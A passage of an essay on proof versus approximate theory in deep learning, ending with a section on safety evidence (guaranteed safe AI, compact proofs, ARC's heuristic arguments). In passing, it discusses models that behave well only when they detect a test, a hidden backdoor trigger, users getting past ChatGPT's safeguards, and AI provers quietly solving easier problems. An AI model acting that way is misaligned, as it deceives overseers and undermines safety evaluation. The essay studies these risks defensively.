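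They also found a gap in the reasoning. Random drift may spread the weights as widely as possible across different training runs. But that does not imply that the hidden layer of a single trained network leaves as much uncertainty as possible about the input, which the theory requires. Anyone trying to prove the argument would probably have got stuck at this step.

### The reply and later measurements

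Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, describe the argument that followed. While the critique was under public review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe's group did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe's group tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Another group then developed a new estimator and found both phases with ReLU.

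The estimators disagreed because the quantity they were estimating was badly defined. In 2019, Amjad and Geiger proved that if the inputs are continuous and the network has no internal randomness, I(X;T) is infinite for tanh and many other common neurons. If one counts only the patterns in a finite dataset, I(X;T) usually stays at its maximum, which is 12 bits for 4,096 patterns. Any change in the measured value therefore comes from the bins or noise the researcher added.

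Geiger concluded that the measurements often reflect geometry instead of information. If a layer moves images of the same class closer together, more of them fall into the same bin, and the estimated information drops. Of the 20 sets of experiments in his review, six showed compression, five did not, and nine gave mixed results. One of the five was by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alexander Alemi, on infinitely wide networks. Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it.

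Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by training networks whose neurons could take only a limited number of values, which let them calculate the information exactly. On the original task, every layer had a fitting phase and the output layer always compressed. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed in tanh networks, and none did in ReLU networks. The compression Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw was therefore real, and Saxe and colleagues were right that it depends on the type of neuron.

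Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, went further and used neurons that are either on or off. Even then, estimates of information can be wrong if there are too few examples. Twenty independent neurons that are each on half the time carry 20 bits, but an estimate from 1,000 examples cannot exceed about 10 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore measured only layers small enough for reliable estimates. They trained 375 networks on four datasets, and most lost at least a quarter of their peak information about the input by the end of training. But networks that compressed more were not consistently more accurate.

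Supporters still report favourable results. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) found both phases in the pretraining of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, but a model with 1 billion never came close to the theoretical optimum. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study in which ReLU networks compressed when part of the input was irrelevant to the task. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory using synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have when taken together, and reports compression in many cases where the standard version finds none.

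The evidence now supports only the weak claim that some networks compress in some sense during training. The stronger claim, that a compression phase explains why deep networks generalise, has failed. A reformulated theory may do better, but it needs to pass new tests because it was designed with knowledge of the earlier failures.

### Flat minima and rescaling

Saxe and colleagues compared this outcome with what happened to another popular idea, that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the weights need not be precise, which suggests that the network computes a simple function. Experiments had found that flatter solutions had lower test error in some settings.

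In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that sharpness can change without any change in what the network computes. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The two-parameter loss ½(xy − 1)² used earlier has the same property, because it depends only on the product xy. The points (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function and so make the same errors on new data, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 10,000 at the second. A few lines of algebra, without an experiment, therefore show that sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises.

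Huang and Deng describe two replies, one of which replaces curvature with local entropy, a measure of how many good solutions lie near a given one. They believe this removes the ambiguity. But "near" still refers to distances between weights, which rescaling also changes, so the definition needs a convention about scale.

The other reply uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which are tighter at flat minima. This version is safer because a weak guarantee at a sharp minimum does not rule out good generalisation there, so Dinh's examples do not contradict the theorem.

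The idea also led to a useful training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Ordinary training probably doesn't produce weights as lopsided as (100, 0.01), so flatness may still be informative for comparing networks trained in similar ways. This claim is narrower than the original, and researchers have to check it separately for each kind of training.

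### Substitutes for proof

Theorists who work without proofs can still make their mistakes easier to find. One way is to state predictions before running an experiment. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did this to some extent when they said they expected the phases to be even more distinct in larger networks. But Lorenzen and colleagues found that networks with many neurons per layer lost no information, although the later results on language models are closer to the prediction.

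Precise predictions are better tests of a theory. The central flow had no adjustable constants that could be fitted to the measured swings, and Cagnetta and colleagues derived scaling exponents largely from the statistics of text. Such work is still unusual. Most research in the field is exploratory, and a researcher who tries enough settings will find some that suit almost any theory.

Theorists can also state where they expect their results to stop holding. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested tanh networks on small artificial tasks, but wrote, "we are convinced that our analysis and observations are general". If they had limited the claim to neurons like tanh, the ReLU results would not have contradicted it. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, listed conditions under which the central flow became inaccurate, such as very large steps. Huang and Deng treat explicit limits of validity as part of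 a physicist's method, and recent physics-like papers are fairly good at giving them.

Testing a theory in a new setting is especially easy in this field. Saxe's group already had the original code and only had to change the type of neuron. But these tests are often done late, and usually by someone other than the theory's inventors. Developers relied on OpenAI's 2020 scaling exponents for about two years before DeepMind corrected them, and muP was well established before Kosson and colleagues measured whether its assumption about updates held throughout training.

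When a test fails, other researchers need to know. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning conferences handle this badly, and propose a separate track for refutations and critiques. The large conferences have no editors who can withdraw a flawed paper or attach a correction after publication. Reviewers have only a few weeks to find mistakes, and NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. Many refutations therefore appear only on blogs or social media. Published critiques may also get little attention. One critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2 per cent as many citations as the original paper.

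Some of their examples involve mathematics. A prize-winning paper in 2022 claimed to prove that a technique protects privacy, but critics pointed out that one of the proof's assumptions was stronger than its conclusion. In another case, researchers at OpenAI gave a formula for how far a language model's output distribution moves if one samples n answers and keeps only the best:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

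Many later studies treated the value from this formula as exact, but it is only an upper limit. If a model always gives the same answer, choosing the best of four answers changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether the correct values would change those studies' results.

Correction worked better for the information bottleneck, because a leading conference published the critique about a year after the theory became popular. Researchers use all these substitutes for proof, but only when they individually decide the work is worth their time. A refutations track would give them more reason to do it. It would help math-like theory too, since the error in the privacy proof also got through peer review.

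### A formula proved decades later

Approximate results sometimes turn out to be provable. The best-known case is that of spin glasses, the disordered magnets that early theorists compared with neural networks. In 1975, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a model with N spins, each +1 or −1, in which every pair interacts with a random strength. Some pairs have lower energy when their spins are equal and others when they are opposite, so no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. Physicists wanted to know the lowest possible energy per spin when N is very large.

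This requires the average of ln Z, where Z is a sum over all arrangements. The average of a power of Z is much easier to calculate, so Sherrington and Kirkpatrick used the replica method, which starts from the identity

ln Z = limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n approaches 0

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the system. The method is to find a formula for whole numbers and then let n shrink to zero, assuming without any guarantee that the formula also holds when n is a fraction.

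Their answer for the lowest energy was about −0.80 per spin, but the same calculation gave a negative entropy at zero temperature. This is impossible because entropy here is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, and there is always at least one arrangement. Simulations also suggested a different energy, about −0.76. Around 1980, Giorgio Parisi traced the problem to the assumption that all the copies are interchangeable. He divided them into groups, the groups into smaller groups, and so on without end, and obtained −0.763. This was even stranger mathematically, because it meant dividing zero copies into groups.

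In 2003, Francesco Guerra proved that Parisi's formula is a bound on the true value. He gradually transformed the model into a simpler one that he could solve, and showed that the error never changed sign along the way. In a 2006 paper, Michel Talagrand proved that the bound is exact. Mathematicians have also confirmed replica calculations about learning. In 2003, Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Elizabeth Gardner's 1988 formula for how many patterns a simple network can store.

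Physicists therefore had the right answer about 25 years before the proof. They had also found the error in the first answer without a proof, by noticing an impossible entropy and running simulations. This is good evidence that approximate theory can correct itself, but the example is a favourable one. Everyone agreed on the model and the quantity to calculate, so mathematicians had an exact statement to prove. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's theory had no such statement, because its central quantity was infinite or constant unless someone chose the bins. The central flow is much closer to Parisi's case, since it is a definite equation that one can compare with gradient descent.

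### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

In 1993, the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn considered whether their field should accept more work like Parisi's. In *Theoretical Mathematics*, they compared speculation in mathematics to theoretical physics, and proof to the experiments that test it. They valued speculation but warned of its risks. If someone announces a result with only a sketch of the proof, others may build on a mistake. If the result is right, whoever fills in the details gets little credit, so the details may never appear and the area may stagnate. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label conjectures as conjectures, and a large share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the proof.

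One of their examples was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that counting theorems measures this poorly. Early in his career, he had proved many results about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the subject, partly because his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. With his later theorem, he therefore spent much of his time explaining his way of thinking, which many people went on to use.

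Jaffe and Quinn's rule about labels takes almost no effort to follow, and some deep learning theorists already follow it. Berthier calls his results on the edge of stability conjectures, and Cohen and colleagues describe their derivation as informal. The fear that nobody will fill in the details seems less justified here, because Berthier began looking for a more rigorous version of the central flow within about two years. Thurston's argument also applies, since researchers understood self-stabilisation before anyone had proved a theorem about it. But people also felt they understood the information bottleneck, so a sense of understanding needs checking as much as a formula does.

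### Proofs written by AI

Both sides in 1993 assumed that proofs take a lot of time and effort to produce, but AI is now changing that. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One of them, LeanMarathon, uses four specialised agents to translate results from research papers into Lean, and has produced complete versions of seven recent theorems.

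Lean checks a proof without relying on its author's reputation, so an AI's proof that passes is as trustworthy as a person's. This removes much of Jaffe and Quinn's worry about unreliable results, at least for results written in Lean. It does not address Thurston's concern, because a successful check does not explain why a theorem is true. He wrote that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that mathematicians also wanted to understand the result.

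Systems that write proofs in Lean generally start from a fixed statement to prove. Learning theorists often have to work out the statement as they go. Zhang, Tang and colleagues built VALG, a system of AI agents, for this kind of work. VALG starts from an open question and surveys the literature, separating theoretical results from observations about practice. It then explores several formulations in parallel, each specifying the model, the algorithm, the assumptions about the data and the quantity to analyse.

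Once VALG has chosen a statement, it maps out the smaller results that the proof needs and checks that they fit together before proving them one at a time. Separate AI reviewers look for gaps, misused citations and awkward special cases. If a proof fails, the system decides whether the fault is in a single derivation, the plan or the statement. It changes the statement only in the last case, and records how the new version differs from the original question. This guards against a common failure of AI systems, solving an easier problem than the one they were given.

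Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried VALG on nine problems from five open-question papers at COLT 2026, a leading conference on learning theory. It produced 22 theorems, and two of the nine runs fully answered the original question. The other seven gave special cases, results for a restricted method, or theorems that need an extra condition. VALG writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language and leaves checking in Lean as a separate step, so its theorems are not yet as certain as machine-checked ones. The problems were also fairly remote from training large models. One of the five papers concerned deep learning directly, but its question was about learning that works for any distribution of data rather than about typical training runs. Others concerned the privacy of learning algorithms and estimating an average from single bits.

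### If proofs become cheap

Even when a proof is easy to produce, it is only as useful as its assumptions, and Lean cannot check whether those hold for real networks. Lean would have rejected the original proof for Adam, because the theorem was false, but it would have accepted the 2022 privacy theorem, because the theorem's assumption was stronger than its conclusion and so implied it. Machine checking can at least expose hidden assumptions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues describe the AI4SLT project, in which people and AI rewrote part of statistical learning theory in Lean and found unstated assumptions and missing steps in the standard versions.

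It is therefore reasonable to expect choosing assumptions to become the limiting step, but this is an inference that VALG's results do not settle. Seven of its nine runs ended with a changed or restricted statement, which shows how much of the work lies in formulating a problem. But they ended that way because the system could not prove the original statement, so proofs in this field were still hard to produce in September 2026.

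If proofs become easy to produce, some of the arguments between the two camps will weaken. Ren argues that fine-tuning methods change too quickly for theorists to keep up with proofs, which would no longer be true if an AI system could analyse a new method in a few days. Theorists could also hand over their conjectures for proof sooner. An obvious candidate is a bound on how far gradient descent strays from the central flow, which no one has yet proved.

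Physics-like theorists would still have plenty to do, because finding good assumptions depends on measurement. The clipping theorem came from measuring how abruptly gradients change in real networks, and the better bounds for power-law data depended on noticing that real spectra follow power laws. Assumptions do not always have to be realistic. A bound that assumes a convex loss helped set learning rates for language models, whose losses are not convex, but only experiments showed that it was worth using. If AI systems can prove thousands of theorems about learning, researchers will need a quick way to find the few that describe real networks.

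AI agents can run experiments too, so experiments on small networks may not stay scarce. Experiments on the largest models will remain expensive, and outsiders usually cannot run them at all. An assumption that holds in small tests may fail at a larger scale.

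## Whether safety claims need guarantees

Rigour seems hardest to give up when the purpose is safety, because people may get hurt if an assumption fails, whereas a failed assumption about training at a larger scale may waste an expensive run. Physics-like theory mostly describes typical behaviour, but safety often depends on rare failures. Simon and colleagues say that the theory they see emerging favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

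### Rare failures and clean tests

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses. If people use it a billion times a day, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that 3,000 random tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.001 this is about 5 per cent, so 3,000 clean tests support only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, n clean tests rule out rates above about 3/n:

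| Clean tests | Failure rate ruled out, at 95% confidence | Failures a day still possible at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | Above 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | Above 1 in a billion | 1 |

People can easily claim too much from such tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without any. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per million miles would take about 3 million miles without a failure.

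The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Attackers search for inputs that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also recognise a test and behave well only then, in which case even billions of passed tests would be little evidence of how it behaves in use.

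Average-case theory has a similar weakness. Suppose a system's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and any error above 6 is dangerous. Dangerous errors then occur about once in a billion uses. Now suppose that one input in 10,000 is unusual, and that errors on these inputs have a standard deviation of 10. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.5 per cent, so the original theory still describes ordinary behaviour very well. But dangerous errors occur in about 27 of every million uses, nearly 28,000 times as often as the theory predicts.

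### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, which requires three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or other checkable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

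For example, a warehouse robot might travel at 2 metres per second and take one second and one metre to stop. Its specification is that it must never hit a person while moving. The world model assumes that people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction. While the robot brakes, it moves one metre and a person can come 1.5 metres closer, so it meets this specification if it always starts braking before anyone is within 2.5 metres. The guarantee covers every path a person might take, so it doesn't require predicting what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach to human behaviour because they doubt that a model of people could be both highly accurate and easy to understand.

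A safety guarantee can be an absolute proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes more reliable with more computation.

They support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence that theory can make engineering safer. But structural engineers rely on approximate physics, measured material strengths and safety margins, so the example supports physics-like theory at least as well as it supports proof.

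### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only what the specification and the world model capture. If someone runs through the warehouse at 4 metres per second, the robot has to start braking at 5 metres, and the proof for 2.5 metres no longer applies.

Errors in the world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps supports only a (1 − ε)^n probability of success. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is 37 per cent. For the proof to support a failure rate below one in a million over those 1,000 steps, the model could be wrong at most about once in a billion steps.

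They reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one, but it doesn't make the model accurate. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate enough world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a safety model has to cover every relevant effect of anything the system might do.

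Specifications are hard to write for general-purpose systems. Engineers can define a collision precisely, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network's internal activity.

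Finally, verification does not yet scale to modern networks. Most methods prove only that small changes to a particular input will not change the output. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to the inside of a Transformer. For example, its method can certify which tokens receive the most attention for all inputs in a limited region around a given one, but not for inputs outside that region.

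Developers can sometimes verify a network's output instead of the network itself. If an AI system writes a control program for a robot, a verifier can check the program even if the network is opaque. This has become more practical since 2024, because AI systems can now write many proofs that a computer can check. The approach suits software and machinery much better than open-ended conversation, where proving safety would still require a definition of harm and an accurate model of society.

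### The safety case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a technology is hard to regulate if nobody can clearly describe it. They hope that learning mechanics will identify the variables and mechanisms that matter in large models, which would help with reliability, oversight and control. They also expect it to contribute to safety by supporting mechanistic interpretability.

Regulators have to decide what developers should measure, and whether the results of a safety experiment on a small model apply to a large one. An approximate theory could help with both, as muP already helps developers transfer learning rates from small models to large ones. These questions concern whole classes of models, so a good prediction of typical behaviour may be enough.

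The objection that learning mechanics cannot audit a particular model is more serious when safety is at stake. Suppose someone has hidden a trigger in a model, and the trigger appears once in a million tokens and raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, far less than the differences researchers normally care about. A theory that predicted the average loss almost perfectly would not distinguish this model from a safe one. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. They accept this for the sake of a simple theory, but a sabotaged model could well be one of those cases.

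The link to interpretability is the best answer to this objection, since interpretability researchers do study particular models. But the auditor would then rely on interpretability findings, and learning mechanics would help only by showing which interpretability methods to trust. Two lines of research try to draw more definite conclusions from a model's internal workings.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretability to prove how accurate particular trained models are. They trained 151 small Transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

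Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do this. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They used these facts to write programs that calculate a lower limit on a model's accuracy from its weights, and proved that this limit never exceeds the true accuracy. The proof for one model consists of this general proof and a record of running the program on that model's weights.

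The simplest program tries all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the model's structure. If the model answers correctly on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the full input. Still shorter programs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
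|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the model | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method needs about 4 million times less computation than the first, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than 5 percentage points lower. That difference matters for a safety claim because the models' true error rate is 0.08 per cent and the second proof allows almost 60 times as many errors. Such a proof could not rule out a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

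The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models is how small unexplained errors combine. If 100 components each add an error of size 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 10. A proof that cannot show the errors partly cancel has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless.

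Researchers also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that represents a network's activity in many layers as a combination of shared features. The proof follows the crosscoder's errors through the network. If each layer can at most double an error, ten layers can multiply it by up to 1,024, and every layer also adds its own error.

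The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within a single block of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. One reason is that many features act on the same neuron, and on average the strongest accounted for only about 30 per cent of the total. Changing how they trained the crosscoder raised this share to 80 per cent but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20 per cent. The higher share should make proofs easier, but as of 2026 nobody has a useful compact proof for a complete language model, even a very small one.

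### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about unexplained errors with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is trying to develop a method for doing this. Its heuristic arguments are formal calculations that assume parts of a system are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. These arguments are defeasible, meaning new information about the system can overturn their estimates.

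ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability is 10^(−18), so estimating it by waiting for catastrophes would take about 10^18 tests. Someone who knows this structure can instead estimate each event's probability separately, with about 3 million tests in total, and multiply the results.

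The estimate depends on the assumption that the three events are independent. If one input in 100 million triggered all three together, the probability of catastrophe would be at least 10^(−8), or 10 billion times the estimate. A worst-case bound that used only the three separate probabilities would have allowed for this, because it could not go below one in a million. A heuristic argument gives a much more useful number if the independence assumption holds, but if it fails, somebody has to discover the common cause.

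ARC also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning they never assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Passing 100 tests should not by itself change the estimate of a model's behaviour on any other input. ARC intends this rule to deal with models that behave well only when they detect a test. It conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, a mechanistic method can always estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling can with the same amount of computation.

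Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that the average output of some simple networks can be estimated with less computation than sampling requires. For example, if the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging over 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006 and take much more computation. For a whole network, Wu and colleagues calculate how the averages and correlations of the neurons change from layer to layer, and add corrections for departures from a bell curve.

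The method was tested on plain layered networks with 256 neurons per layer and random weights. With two hidden layers, it was about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of computation, and with four it was 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output neuron would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. With the same amount of computation, a tester could have run about 5,700 random inputs, which would usually miss any event much rarer than 1 in 5,700. The new method had a typical error of less than 30 per cent for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000.

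This is impressive, but the networks were untrained, and their inputs followed a known normal distribution. When ARC announced a public contest to improve the method for eight hidden layers, it acknowledged that trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". Training gives the weights a structure that a method for random weights does not account for. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms, but one of its researchers admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the team does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The plan also needs a reliable definition of catastrophe, which is hard to write for the same reason that specifications are.

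In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says that nobody can yet analyse GPT-5.6's internal workings to predict how often it solves simple mathematics problems. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of such behaviour exist, but less likely than not that finding them will be about as easy as training the model. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 per cent. By his estimate, then, heuristic arguments are unlikely to succeed, though they could be very valuable if they did.

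### Matching the evidence to the claim

The standard of evidence should depend on what a developer claims, how much harm a failure would cause and how often people will use the system.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely makes ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs | A fresh random test set | Available for models of any size |
| A visible failure occurs less than once in a million uses | Millions of representative tests, or an estimate from the model's structure | Tests are possible but expensive; structural estimates work only for small untrained networks |
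| A risk will grow or shrink in a predictable way with scale | An approximate theory or fitted law, checked on models it was not fitted to | Available for some average quantities, such as loss |
| No input in a defined set can cause a defined failure | A proof | Available for some software and machinery, not for whole language models |
| The model will not behave differently when it believes nobody is testing it | Evidence from the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour | No method gives a guarantee for a large model |

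Only the claim about every possible input strictly requires a proof. Average-case theory and random tests cannot support a developer's claim that no attacker can make a system do something, because an attacker will look for the exceptions. If a mistake could kill someone and engineers can define the failure and the environment precisely, as with the warehouse robot, it is reasonable to demand a proof.

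Good statistics are enough to support a claim about a failure rate if the test inputs are representative and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Requiring a proof would often make the claim less informative, since the guaranteed limit may be far above the real failure rate. Generalisation bounds do not solve this problem, because they limit average error and are much too loose to rule out failures that occur once in a million inputs.

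Developers cannot currently meet the appropriate standard for the broadest claim, that a general-purpose model will never cause a catastrophe. They should therefore make narrower claims, such as that a model cannot send data outside a particular computer system. Engineers may be able to prove this by analysing the software that confines the model, without understanding the model itself. They would still need testing and monitoring, which Nguyen calls operational rigour, to catch attacks on the hardware, mistakes by staff and anything else the proof leaves out.
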